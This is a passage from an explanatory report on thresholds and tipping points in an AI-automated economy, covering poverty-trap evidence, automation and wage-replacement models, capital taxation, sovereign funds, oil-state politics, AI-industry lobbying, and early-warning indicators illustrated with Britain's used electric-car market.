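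Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, re-examined the data and came to a different conclusion. Among other things, they object to how Balboni and colleagues handled households with no assets. Balboni and colleagues measured assets on a logarithmic scale, and zero has no logarithm, so they in effect added 1,000 taka to every household's total. The amount added determines how heavily a complete loss counts. If a household falls from 10,000 taka to nothing, the change on this scale is −2.4, but it would be −9.2 if the researchers had added 1 taka and −0.7 if they had added 10,000.

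The threshold disappears with any of the other amounts that Karlan and colleagues tried in their main comparison. If they add 1 taka, households lose on average wherever they start, and if they use plain taka, households gain on average wherever they start. There is also no threshold with 100 taka, which the researchers consider a reasonable guess at the value of the uncounted small tools that even the poorest families own.

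Their other objection is that the apparent threshold may reflect differences between areas. Balboni and colleagues valued each gift at the local price of a cow, so a household could count as above the threshold just because cows were expensive where it lived. Cow prices alone put 769 of the 1,549 households that had owned nothing above the threshold and the other 780 below it. Areas with expensive cows were generally richer and less exposed to river erosion, and poor households' assets grew faster there even without the programme. When Karlan and colleagues analysed the two kinds of area separately, the average path no longer showed the steep section that suggests a threshold.

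They also looked for a threshold in seven similar programmes, in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and another part of Bangladesh, and found no convincing sign of one. They don't claim to have disproved poverty traps, because their data may be too noisy, the gifts may have been too small to reach the threshold, or thresholds may differ so much between households that an average hides them.

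Both teams agree that the Bangladeshi programme made its recipients considerably better off on average. They disagree about whether a gift has to reach a certain size to have a lasting effect, and the evidence that it does is now weak. Other research that Karlan and colleagues cite also suggests that size isn't the only thing that matters. In Ghana, giving people goats without the rest of the programme had no long-run effect, while a village programme built around saving and behaviour did well with very small transfers.

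### When the better job has gone

The gift of a cow could work because a better-paid occupation existed and the neighbours were already in it. Balboni and colleagues estimate that 98% of the poor households depended entirely on wage labour, although only 2% would have been best off specialising in it if they could have borrowed freely. A grant for something like retraining or a van could help an office worker displaced by AI in the same way only if there is still better-paid work to move into.

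Balboni and colleagues' framework shows what happens when there isn't. A household's assets grow by what it saves from its earnings and shrink through wear, so lower earnings raise the threshold. A simple version with invented numbers is

dK/dt = a·K²/(K² + 1) − K

where K is the household's productive assets and a measures how much it could save from a fully equipped business. The fraction is small when K is small, because a cow without a cart earns little.

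| a | Threshold | Level that successful households reach |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2.1 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | none | none |

In the first two rows, a gift of 0.6 lifts a household out of poverty permanently. In the third row its effect fades, and in the last row no gift of any size has a lasting effect. If AI gradually reduced what small businesses can earn, a grant programme that had worked well could therefore stop working quite suddenly. After that, only continuing payments would help.

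### Replacing lost wages

Continuing payments also affect firms, because recipients spend them. Banerjee and Wang's payroll-demand model has an equation for displaced workers who find new local jobs, and it can also describe government payments, as long as the money comes from outside the local economy. This extension is an illustration and not one of their results. Demand is then

M = K·[q − μ·d·(1 − χ)·(1 − x)]

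where χ is the share of lost earnings that the payments replace and the other symbols mean what they did before. The automated resting state disappears when χ exceeds

1 − (κq − d)/(κμd)

which, with the central values for κ, q and μ, gives the following.

| Share of a team that AI can replace | Share of lost earnings the payments must replace |
|---|---|
| 36% | 4% |
| 37% | 36% |
| 37.5% | 52% |
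| 38% | 67% |
| 39% | 96% |
| 42% | more than 100% |

At 37.5%, the critical replacement rate and the critical mass of firms are both 51.9%, because replacing 51.9% of lost wages when every firm has automated supports as much local spending as 51.9% of firms keeping full teams.

The required replacement rate rises by about 30 percentage points for each additional percentage point of displacement. Above the upper cutoff of 39.2% displacement, no replacement rate up to 100% is enough. At 42% displacement, a firm with a $1 million payroll gains $28,500 a year by automating, even when customers have as much money as before. The payments would have to reach about 174% of the old wages to deter it from automating.

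Payments to displaced workers are an expensive way to steer firms. At 37.5% displacement, they would cost about $195,000 a year per automated firm, whereas a subsidy of $17,800 to each firm that rebuilds its team has the same effect on the firm's choice. If firms look only at current profit and reorganise every five years on average, support can end after about four years. By then the payments would have cost around $505,000 per firm and the subsidy around $19,000. But governments mostly pay displaced workers to help them meet living costs, and the effect on firms is an added benefit. If benefits already replace 40% of lost earnings, the subsidy needed to start a recovery falls from 1.8% of payroll to 0.4%.

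The result depends heavily on where the money comes from, and also on how much firms differ. If half the money came from local taxpayers who would otherwise have spent it in the same way, even full replacement would count as only 50% and fall just short. If firms' costs of keeping a team vary with a standard deviation of 5% of payroll, there is no tipping point, and a replacement rate of 52% raises the share of firms with full teams from about 49% to 58%.

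Giving residents shares in the local firms would not have the same effect. Banerjee and Wang include a version in which owners spend part of their profits locally. These owners would spend some of the money they save on wages, but their profits would shrink once every firm had automated, from $175,000 to $89,000 in the earlier example with margins of 45 and 30 cents. If they spent profits locally at the same rate as employees spend wages, local demand would fall by about 11% when every firm automated, instead of 9%.

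Shares in the AI supplier would bring in money from outside, though perhaps not much. If an automated firm pays $50,000 a year for AI that replaces $375,000 of wages, paying out all of that $50,000 as dividends would replace only 13% of the lost wages. As AI gets cheaper, its sellers' income can replace a smaller share of the wages it displaces.

### Living on capital

People could own other capital too. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the author expects human owners to keep their economic power, but also considers what would happen if AI systems earned wages. Competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since companies can quickly build more computing capacity. If the wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. The author guesses that the disempowerment of everyone by AI systems that do what their owners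 want is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

That is a rough guess in a set of rough notes, and we can infer little about one household from an argument about humans as a group. Suppose a household without wages needs $30,000 a year and earns 5% a year on its savings after tax and inflation. It needs $600,000 to live on the returns. With $700,000 its wealth grows, but with $300,000 its savings run out after about 14 years. This is a genuine threshold caused by a reinforcing loop, with the same arithmetic as the fixed charge on a growing stock in Hayward's example. The median American household had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, including its home.

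A regular payment lowers this threshold. If everyone received $20,000 a year, the same household would need only $200,000 in savings, and the one with $300,000 would grow richer. A payment of $30,000 would remove the threshold. Transfers and ownership therefore work better together than alone, at least for people with moderate savings.

### When owners outgrow the economy

A household above its threshold can still lose ground to richer ones. Suppose that wealthy owners save a share s of their after-tax income from capital, earn a return of r and pay tax at a rate of t on that return. Their wealth then grows at s·r·(1 − t) a year. If the economy grows at g, their wealth outgrows it when

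s·r·(1 − t) > g

Reinvesting returns creates the reinforcing loop. The critical tax rate on returns is 1 − g/(s·r), where s is the share of after-tax returns that is reinvested, r is the rate of return and g is the economy's growth rate. If s is 0.9, r is 8% and g is 5%, the critical rate is about 31%, equivalent to a yearly tax of 2.4% on wealth.

Crossing this value changes little for a long time. With a tax of 25%, the ratio of owners' wealth to the economy rises by 0.4% a year and takes about 170 years to double. With a tax of 35%, it falls by 0.3% a year and takes over 200 years to halve. After 20 years, the ratio would be 8% higher under the 25% tax and 6% lower under the 35% tax. In real data, a decade of strong growth in share prices would hide the difference. As in the one-contact cycling model, a critical value in the strict sense need not produce a sudden change.

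Different returns and growth rates give very different results.

| Return | Growth of the economy | Critical tax rate | What the ratio does at a 25% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 31% | Doubles in about 170 years |
| 12% | 5% | 54% | Doubles in 22 years |
| 20% | 5% | 72% | Doubles in 8 years |
| 20% | 15% | 17% | Halves in 46 years |

A tax that had seemed adequate could leave owners' share rising within a decade if AI raised returns more than growth, though the same tax might be more than enough if AI raised both. Growth of 5% is also far above the roughly 2% that rich economies have now. With 2% growth and an 8% return, the critical tax rate is 72%.

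The saving rate matters as much. Few families reinvest 90% of their returns for generations, because they spend, give money away and divide estates among heirs. With a return of 8% and economic growth of 5%, the wealth of owners who save less than 62.5% of their returns grows more slowly than the economy, even without a tax.

The critical rate is the same in both directions, so there is no hysteresis in the tax rate itself, but a delay in taxing is still hard to undo. If owners pay no tax, the ratio doubles in about 31 years, and a later tax of 35% would take more than two centuries to reverse the doubling. Reversing it in another 31 years would require a tax of about 61%.

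### When the tax slows investment

The formula assumes that the tax doesn't affect the return or the economy's growth. In practice, owners who keep less may invest less. Economists have traditionally worried about this because workers with less equipment produce less and earn lower wages, so they pay part of a tax on capital.

Under full automation there would be no wages to lose, but growth would depend heavily on reinvested returns. In a simple example, all income comes from capital with a fixed return of 8%, owners save 90% of their after-tax income, and everyone else lives on the tax revenue. Capital and the whole economy then both grow at 7.2% × (1 − t), where t is the tax rate. Owners' wealth can't outgrow the economy at any tax rate, so there is no longer a critical value. People without capital receive a share of income equal to the tax rate.

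| Tax rate | Yearly growth | Payments to non-owners at the start (share of initial income) | After 60 years (multiple of initial total income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.4% | 25% | 6.4 |
| 50% | 3.6% | 50% | 4.3 |

Payments start out twice as high with the 50% tax, but after about 39 years the 25% tax provides more. How heavily to tax therefore depends on how much people value income now over income for their children. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood reach a similar conclusion in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, which treats taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that once capital can fully replace workers, inequality will keep rising unless governments tax capital steeply. They argue that governments would have to do this together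 because capital can move abroad.

The simple economy above leaves out that movement and gives every owner the same return. If some owners earned higher returns than others, perhaps because they had early access to the best AI companies, their share would grow at the expense of other owners under any flat tax.

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, claims that there is a different threshold, a level of redistribution below which no amount of automation raises welfare. The threshold comes from an index that multiplies scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so a very low score on one pulls down the total. It is therefore a feature of the index, and an economy that crossed it would not necessarily behave differently. In the preprint's simulations, some learning agents scored well with a lot of automation and little redistribution, so Kandasamy recommends enforcing a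 separate minimum for redistribution.

### A fund that owns the machines

A government can also invest the revenue in capital. Norway has built a fund from its oil income since 1996 that is now worth more than $300,000 per resident, and its governments aim to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year on average. Alaska also invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. These funds show that a state can own a lot of capital on behalf of its people for decades, but not that it could build such a fund from AI profits, because oil lies under a government's own territory and an AI company can choose where to pay tax.

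A fund avoids much of the conflict between redistribution and growth, because it reinvests money that owners would mostly have reinvested themselves. If a fund in the fully automated economy received all the revenue from a 25% tax on private owners and reinvested 80% of its own returns, it would own half of all capital after about 40 years. Its share would rise steadily, with no threshold along the way. But people would receive very little at first, only the 20% of its returns that the fund pays out.

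A fund that owned half of all wealth would still have to save to keep that share. With the tax, private owners' wealth would grow at 5.4% a year, while the tax would add only 2% a year to the fund. The fund would have to reinvest about 43% of its returns to keep up, and could pay out the rest. Without the tax, private wealth would grow at 7.2% a year and the fund would have to reinvest 90%. Households also have to reinvest to keep their share. A family that spends all its investment returns keeps a constant income, but its share of total wealth halves every 13 years even with the tax. It could live comfortably for generations while losing almost all its economic influence.

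A shared fund can at least protect people from having to sell their capital. If a government gave each household shares instead, those with too little capital to live on the returns would sell their shares bit by bit until they had none, perhaps after a single illness or divorce. Alaskans can't sell their claim on the state's fund, though the legislature could stop paying the dividend.

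## Who would keep the tax and transfer rates in place?

Alaska's legislature can cut the state's dividend in any year's budget, and other governments can change most taxes and transfers almost as easily. A tax rate is a fixed parameter only in the short run, because feedback in the system can change it over decades. People who gain from automation can spend part of the gain on lobbying for a lower tax, which leaves them more money for further lobbying.

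### A tax rate inside the loop

In the earlier example, wealthy owners earned an 8% return while the economy grew by 5%. Their wealth kept pace with the economy at a tax rate of 30.6%, and crossing that rate in either direction had only small, slow effects.

Suppose now that political influence follows wealth. In an example with invented numbers, the tax rate starts at its maximum of 35% and falls by half a percentage point for every 1% that owners' wealth grows relative to the economy. A stock market boom then makes the owners richer.

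| Owners' gain from the boom | Tax rate just afterwards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32.5% | The gain fades and the rate is back at 35% after about 22 years |
| 8.9% | 30.6% | Neither changes |
| 20% | 25% | The rate reaches zero after about 35 years |

The system had no critical mass while the government set the rate independently. Now it has one, and a gain of 8.9% is enough to start the slide. If influence had a fifth of this effect on the rate, it would take a gain of 44%.

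Voters could also push the other way. If they raised the tax rate by half a point for each 1% that owners' wealth grew relative to the economy, a rate that started too low, at 25%, would rise and settle at 30.6%. Owners' wealth would end up about 11% larger relative to the economy. The outcome therefore depends on whether growing wealth does more to buy influence or to provoke opposition.

Companies also have more reason to oppose a tax when it has to prevent more automation. In Banerjee and Wang's model of local service firms, a firm with a $1 million payroll would gain about $28,500 a year from an exemption if AI can replace 42% of its team, and about $208,500 if AI can replace 60%. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that companies will try harder to get around a restriction on AI if it sacrifices more value, so they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. They still recommend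 progressive taxes on AI revenue, because stopgaps can provide more time.

### The shifted burden

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that redistribution can succeed economically and still weaken people politically. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has reasons to educate them, keep them productive and retain their consent. Citizens directly supply over 70% of the British government's income, according to BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. If AI companies paid most of the tax and citizens lived mostly on transfers, the government would depend less on citizens and could threaten to cut their income, while they would have little to withhold in return.

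Redistribution would then make people depend on the state, rather than the economy, for protection. Kulveit and colleagues consider that a bad exchange because AI would at the same time reduce the state's need for human officials and soldiers, weakening its other ties to its citizens.

The argument is weaker where elections work, because people do not lose their vote when they stop paying tax. Many pensioners, for example, live largely on transfers and pay little income tax, yet politicians are afraid to cut their benefits, partly because older people vote in large numbers. But pensioners usually feel that they earned their pensions through decades of contributions. A generation that had never worked might not feel as entitled to support, or might not persuade others that it was.

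### States that live on oil

Oil states are the closest thing to a test, because some of them get most of their revenue without taxing their people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income, religion and each country's earlier politics. Ross estimated that oil lowered the democracy scores of countries as dependent on it as Kuwait or Nigeria by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale.

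Ross tested whether low taxes could explain this. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and including those taxes in the analysis cut oil's estimated effect by 17%. That supports the idea behind the shifted burden, but most of the effect would have to come from other causes, such as spending on patronage and internal security. Ross also cites the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes in the region had ever led people to demand democracy.

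The effect depends on how rich a country already is. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no oil exports began exporting $10 billion of oil a year.

| Income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

By this estimate, the countries where AI companies are likely to pay the most tax would face the least risk. Norway, Britain and the United States all found oil without becoming noticeably less democratic.

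Ross found that the first oil exports did the most harm and each further dollar did less, whereas a threshold would make the harm jump at some high level of dependence. But the shape of his curve came largely from how he entered oil and income into his equation, so his results cannot rule out such a jump.

Haber and Menaldo challenged this line of research in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil differ from those without it in many ways that researchers can't measure, and any of these could explain why the countries with oil are less democratic. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data going back to 1800 to test whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on resources. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, eight showed the expected pattern, 19 showed the opposite and 26 showed no clear pattern. Ross himself had reported in a footnote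 that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant once he allowed each country its own fixed starting point.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced any oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced significant amounts. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross found clear evidence that oil held back democracy after about 1980, but no reliable evidence that it did so before then. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

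They also object that Haber and Menaldo compared oil states only with their own past. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries democratized much more, so the right comparison, with those countries, shows that oil held democracy back.

This history fits the shifted-burden argument well. Oil did little political harm while private companies kept the money and more once governments collected it, and a heavy tax on AI companies would also give governments the money. However, Andersen and Ross add, citing other studies, that oil income helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. The effect was also modest in most of their estimates. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score by about one point out of 100 over five years when they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points when they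 dated it to 1984.

Andersen and Ross suspect that oil-rich dictatorships crossed a threshold of financial power in the mid to late 1970s and could then withstand the wave of democratisation that swept away other dictatorships, but they write that they can't prove it. Their data show that the effect of oil changed after a certain date, but don't show an amount of oil at which a country tips.

According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning showed that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Oil money seems to strengthen whoever controls the state, and who that is differs between countries.

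### Asking people for tax

Experiments can test the link between taxes and political engagement more directly. In 2016 the government of Kasaï-Central, a province of the Democratic Republic of Congo, ran the first general property tax campaign in the city of Kananga. It randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods collectors visited first. They went from door to door, gave each owner a tax number, wrote it on a wall of the house, and asked for payment on the spot.

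*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) found that the share of owners who paid the tax rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an assessment of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost people about a day's household income on average, so the increase reflects more than politeness to surveyors. The effect showed no sign of fading over an average of eight months.

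Being on the register made people more likely to take part, but those who paid the tax were no more likely to do so than those who didn't. Most of the comments at the meetings linked future payment to better services. One resident complained about erosion and asked why people should pay while the government did nothing. Weigel thinks this looks most like bargaining, in which people have influence because the government wants something they can refuse to give. People who only received transfers would have no such leverage.

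Laboratory games give similar evidence. In *Accountability and taxation* (Sjursen 2023), one player acted as leader and could invest a $2 fund for both players or keep some of it. The other could pay five cents to take 50 cents from the leader. Players punished leaders more readily when the fund came from tax on money they had earned than when it was a windfall, though the difference was small, at 0.19 standard deviations. Neither earning the money nor holding it before it was taxed had a statistically significant effect alone.

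A tax on AI companies' profits would lack both features, since citizens would neither have earned the money nor have had it in their pockets. *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, describes similar games with 371 residents of Kampala, in which players who had paid tax were 13% more likely to punish leaders. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013), a study of 1,863 people in Indonesia, is less encouraging. According to Sjursen's summary, simulated tax payments made people say they were more willing to monitor the government but did not significantly change their political activity.

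It may be possible to create the same attitude without a tax. Earlier findings suggest that the link depends on people feeling that they own the public budget, as Alvarado et al. (2024) note in introducing an experiment in Peruvian villages. Governments could encourage that feeling, for example by sending each resident a yearly statement of their share in a public fund. Many Alaskans regard the state's oil dividend as rightfully theirs, though they did nothing to earn the oil.

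None of these experiments could have detected a threshold, because each compared having a tax with not having one, without varying the rate. In Kananga, households that collectors visited several times took part no more than households they visited once, which is weak evidence that the step from no contact to some contact matters most. ICTD, a research centre that studies taxation in lower-income countries, cautions that the campaign was a first encounter with the tax and can't show how people respond to further collection. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment in a rich country, which would test what happens when people who have always paid tax stop paying it.

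### Lobbying, protest and delay

The AI industry's political spending is growing from a low base. OpenAI spent roughly $1.8 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, about seven times as much as in 2023. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterm elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI rules.

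The industry is therefore spending on both sides. These funds disagree mainly about safety rules and whether states may set them, so they are poor evidence of how companies would fight a tax on automation. But they show that the money for such a fight is available.

Public pressure has also had results. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In early 2026 legislators in several states, including New York, proposed a pause on building data centres, as residents complained about electricity bills and water use. As with the election funds, most of this pressure concerns matters other than jobs.

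One writer posted a simulation on an online forum to estimate whether such a reaction would come in time. One side of the model is the share of economic power held by the leading AI laboratories, which grows with their technical lead, the value of the work that AI takes over and their market share. The key parameter is a multiplier that sets how much a lead in AI helps a laboratory extend that lead.

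On the other side, the public becomes aware of unemployment after about a year and a half, and laws follow about two and a half years later. Lobbying meanwhile weakens the laws. The strength of the reaction is

policy × (1 − capture)

where capture is the share of a law's effect that lobbying removes. If lawmakers pass a strong policy but lobbying removes 90% of its effect, only a tenth is left. The writer calls this the reaction illusion, because the government seems to respond while companies carry on much as before.

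In the main scenario, effective action is possible only until around 2027. The laboratories reach 60% of economic power, which the writer treats as the crisis point, around 2031 with fast job losses and around 2038 or 2041 with slower ones. At that point, the reaction is at less than 8% of its full strength in every scenario. The writer puts the probability of a stable autocracy or something like it within 20 years at 55% to 65%.

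The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. The two delays add up to four years, which puts the deadline at 2027, four years before 2031. The same subtraction would give 2034 or 2037 in the slower scenarios. The 60% is a modelling choice, as the writer acknowledges, and the model treats the laboratories as a single bloc although they compete with each other and with Chinese companies. Contrary to the post, the formula can't turn negative unless capture exceeds 100%.

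Capture is the weakest part, as the writer acknowledges, and its growth rate is based on a few years of rising lobbying budgets. If OpenAI's lobbying spending kept growing sevenfold a year, by 2028 it would roughly equal all US federal lobbying spending in 2024, a little over $4 billion. But OpenAI's spending grew much more slowly in 2025. Spending is also an uncertain guide to how many laws a company can block. For example, the industry lobbied hard for the ban but lost the vote 99 to 1.

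The idea that delays and lobbying multiply each other's effects is still useful, because a government can shorten the delay without knowing how strong capture will be. The writer suggests a permanent regulator that can act without a new law each time, which might cut the response time from 3–5 years to under 18 months. For taxes, the equivalent would be a rate that rises automatically when a published measure, such as labour's share of income, falls below a set level.

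### Making a rate hard to reverse

Taxes with a few rich payers and no obvious recipients have often been short-lived. Twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxed individuals' net wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017. Policies with built-in protection have a mixed record.

| Protection | Policy | What lasted | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | US income tax (1913) | The power to tax incomes | The top rate, which was 94% in 1944 and 28% in 1988 |
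| Constitution | Alaska's oil fund (1976) | The capital, which legislators cannot spend | The formula for the dividend |
| Earmarked money | US Social Security (1935) | The payroll tax and the pensions | Some benefits, which Congress trimmed in 1983 |
| Earmarked money | Chad's oil revenue law (1999) | Very little | The rules on spending, which parliament voted to rewrite in December 2005 |
| Many recipients | US health reform (2010) | Insurance for millions of low earners | The fine for going without insurance |
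| Many recipients | Australia's carbon price (2012) | The tax cuts that compensated households | The carbon price itself, which ended in 2014 |

These well-known cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that a protection covers only what it names. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital, while an ordinary law set the formula for the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature did not have to follow the formula. A candidate who promised full payments won the next governor's election, but legislators still haven't gone back to the formula.

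Whether earmarking lasts seems to depend on who is guarding it. Chad promised the World Bank, which helped finance its oil pipeline, that most of the oil revenue would go to priorities such as health and schools. Its parliament changed the earmarking law little more than two years after exports began, and the Bank's suspension of loans did not restore the original rules. American pensioners, who have paid into Social Security for decades and know roughly what they are due, are far more effective guards than a foreign lender.

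Recipients defend a benefit, but that doesn't always protect the tax that pays for it. Australian households lost nothing when the government abolished the carbon price, because they kept their tax cuts. In the United States, an attempt to repeal much of the health reform failed by one vote in the Senate in July 2017, but five months later Congress abolished the unpopular fine for not having insurance with little difficulty. Benefits can be cut too, as when Congress tightened the rules for low earners' health insurance in 2025.

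A tax on automation would probably last longer if every resident received an equal share of the revenue, so that a lower rate meant a smaller cheque. Even then, small cuts would be hard to block. A cut worth $1 billion a year to 1,000 owners gives each $1 million and costs 100 million recipients $10 each. Lobbyists would have an incentive to ask for one such cut at a time. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any reduction would help prevent this.

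Writing the rate into a constitution would be riskier. In Banerjee and Wang's model, the permanent tax or subsidy that keeps firms' teams in place rises from about 3% of payroll to about 21% as AI improves. A rate fixed at 3% would soon be useless, and one fixed at 21% would do damage in the meantime. A constitution could instead protect the formula that sets the rate, though companies would then have a strong interest in how officials measure automation.

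## Can a critical value be found before it is crossed?

A formula that keeps a tax above its critical value requires an estimate of that value. Crossing the value would reveal it, but in a system with hysteresis, returning the tax to that value would not restore the old state. For about two decades, ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that a system is nearing a critical value before it leaves its old state. The sign they use most is how fast the system recovers from small shocks.

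### Slower recovery

In the two-contact model, the town can settle at a low share of adopters. If a festival temporarily wins over a few extra people, the share drifts back afterwards because people drop out faster than persuasion replaces them. As b approaches its critical value of about 5.58, persuasion replaces almost as many people as drop out, so the return takes longer and longer. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

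The recovery rate is minus the sum of the loop gains at the resting state. The other columns can be calculated from it when the random shocks are small.

| b | Recovery rate | Spells until a small deviation halves | Part of a deviation left after one spell | Typical size of fluctuations (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 55% | 1 |
| 4.5 | 0.43 | 1.6 | 65% | 1.2 |
| 5.5 | 0.11 | 6.3 | 90% | 2.3 |
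| 5.57 | 0.03 | 24 | 97% | 4.6 |

Fluctuations grow because a system that recovers slowly still carries most of the last shock when the next one arrives. Statisticians can measure the last two columns without knowing which feedback loops are operating, using the lag-1 autocorrelation and the variance. The lag-1 autocorrelation measures how closely each reading resembles the one before, and the variance is the square of the typical size of the fluctuations.

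An early warning requires a lot of data. Telling the first row from the second with reasonable confidence requires about 480 readings in each state, taken one spell apart. Telling the first row from the third requires about 30. If a spell lasts three months, the first comparison needs 120 years of data in each state and the second needs seven and a half.

### Flips that give no warning

In the emergency department with 7.5 new problems an hour, a small deviation from the usual backlog halves in about 1.4 hours. The halving time is the same an hour before a large bus crash as it was a month earlier, so recovery times give no warning of the collapse. Hastings and colleagues add that several shocks in quick succession can flip a system that would have survived each of them alone.

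A system can also tip because conditions change too fast, without first recovering more slowly from setbacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers keep raising the level of skill they expect. Workers close the gap at a rate of 50% a year, but give up if it exceeds 10 points. If the expected level rises by 4 points a year, the gap settles at 8 and workers never give up. If it rises by 6 points a year, the gap grows toward 12, and workers give up after about three and a half years. The critical value is the speed at which expectations rise, 5 points a year, not any level of skill. Until workers give up, they recover from a small setback equally fast in both cases.

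Whether a warning appears also depends on how much the parts of a system differ. In Krueger and colleagues' fibre bundle, moderate differences in strength make the failures grow as the collapse approaches, which gives some warning, while a bundle of equally strong fibres can collapse without any. They trace the early-warning indicators to physics, where some of the underlying properties are exact only for infinitely large systems.

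In the basic version of Banerjee and Wang's model of local service firms, all firms are identical and reorganise at a fixed average rate. Recovery therefore would not slow down before the upper cutoff of 39.2% displacement, and a few firms that automated by mistake would rebuild their teams as fast at 39% as at 36%. But the profit from keeping a team would shrink steadily, from $16,500 a year at 37.5% displacement to nothing at the cutoff. In such a market, firms' accounts would give better warning than fluctuations in employment.

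Slow recovery can also be a false alarm. In the one-contact cycling model with b at 0.19, a small deviation takes about 70 years to halve because b is close to its critical value of 0.20. Yet raising b to 0.21 brings the share of cyclists to only 4.8%. Slow recovery shows that the loops are nearly in balance, but not how far the system will move once the balance shifts.

### Britain's used electric cars

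Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) applied these indicators to the British car market in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, first circulated in 2023. They call the signals "opportunity" signals because they consider a tipping point towards battery cars desirable. Using data from Auto Trader, Britain's largest car-selling website, they calculated the share of advert views that went to battery cars each day from the start of 2018 to July 2023. About 94% of the adverts were for used cars.

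Interest in electric cars jumped on five occasions. The first two jumps followed government announcements, in February and November 2020, of an end to sales of new petrol cars. The third came with a fuel shortage in September 2021, and the last two with spikes in fuel prices in March and June 2022. Boulton and colleagues measured how many days electric cars' share of views took to fall three quarters of the way back after each jump. It took more than six times as long after the June 2022 jump as after the November 2020 one.

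Boulton and colleagues then removed the long-term trend and calculated autocorrelation and variance over a moving two-year window. Both rose, and their tests put the probability of such a rise occurring by chance at 1.6% for autocorrelation and below 0.1% for variance. Among cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000, the electric share of views began to rise sharply in December 2022. They concluded that parts of the market may have passed a tipping point.

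The return times are weaker evidence than they look. A government announcement is news for a few days, while a high fuel price can last for weeks and keep people interested throughout. Because the short disturbances came before the long ones, return times could have lengthened even if the market's resilience never changed. Boulton and colleagues argue that looking at relative changes after each event controls for differences between events, but this controls for a disturbance's size, not its duration.

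The journal published its referees' comments. Lennart Baumgärtner pointed out that one spike affects every two-year window that contains it, which may explain the jumps in the indicators. He also doubted the significance test, which compares the real series with randomly shuffled versions. Shuffling breaks a spike of several days into single days scattered over the years, so the test may be too easy to pass. Gianluca Grimalda wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to infer a switch to electric cars from so few episodes.

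In reply, Boulton and colleagues agreed that five return times are too few to test for significance, that the spikes break a statistical assumption behind the indicators, and that a tipping point was "not yet firmly established". They suggested that the 2023 upturn happened because many electric cars leased new in 2020 reached the used market when their three-year leases ended, which lowered prices. Buyers would have responded to this outside change in supply with or without a reinforcing loop. However, the extra supply began arriving in March 2023, three months after the researchers' December date for the upturn.

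Battery cars' share of used-car sales has since risen by roughly one percentage point a year. Stone, in *SMMT*, reported a record 1.8% for the third quarter of 2023. The Independent's *EVs take record share of used car market* (2025) gives 2.8% for the same quarter of 2024 and 4.0% for 2025, and Allan (2026), in *EVs lead the charge as used car market grows*, gives about 5% for 2026. Growth in the number of battery cars sold slowed from 44% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 to 21% in the following year, whereas a self-reinforcing change should speed up at such low shares.

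The slow pace doesn't refute the study, because people can only buy used electric cars that someone else bought new a few years earlier. Interest may have tipped while limited supply held back sales. But dealers were still describing the market as at a tipping point in July 2026, according to Broker News' *Used electric car market at tipping point* (2026), and one of them partly credited higher petrol prices. Three years after the data ended, the signal fits a gradual change driven by supply and fuel prices at least as well as a tipping point.

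### Putting a date on it

Some researchers extrapolate the indicators to predict when a system will tip. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls towards zero almost in a straight line. Using the rates at b = 3.5 and b = 4.5 to extend that line gives a critical value of 5.53, close to the true 5.58. But if the measured rate at b = 4.5 were 10% too low, the prediction would be 5.2, and if it were 10% too high, 6.1.

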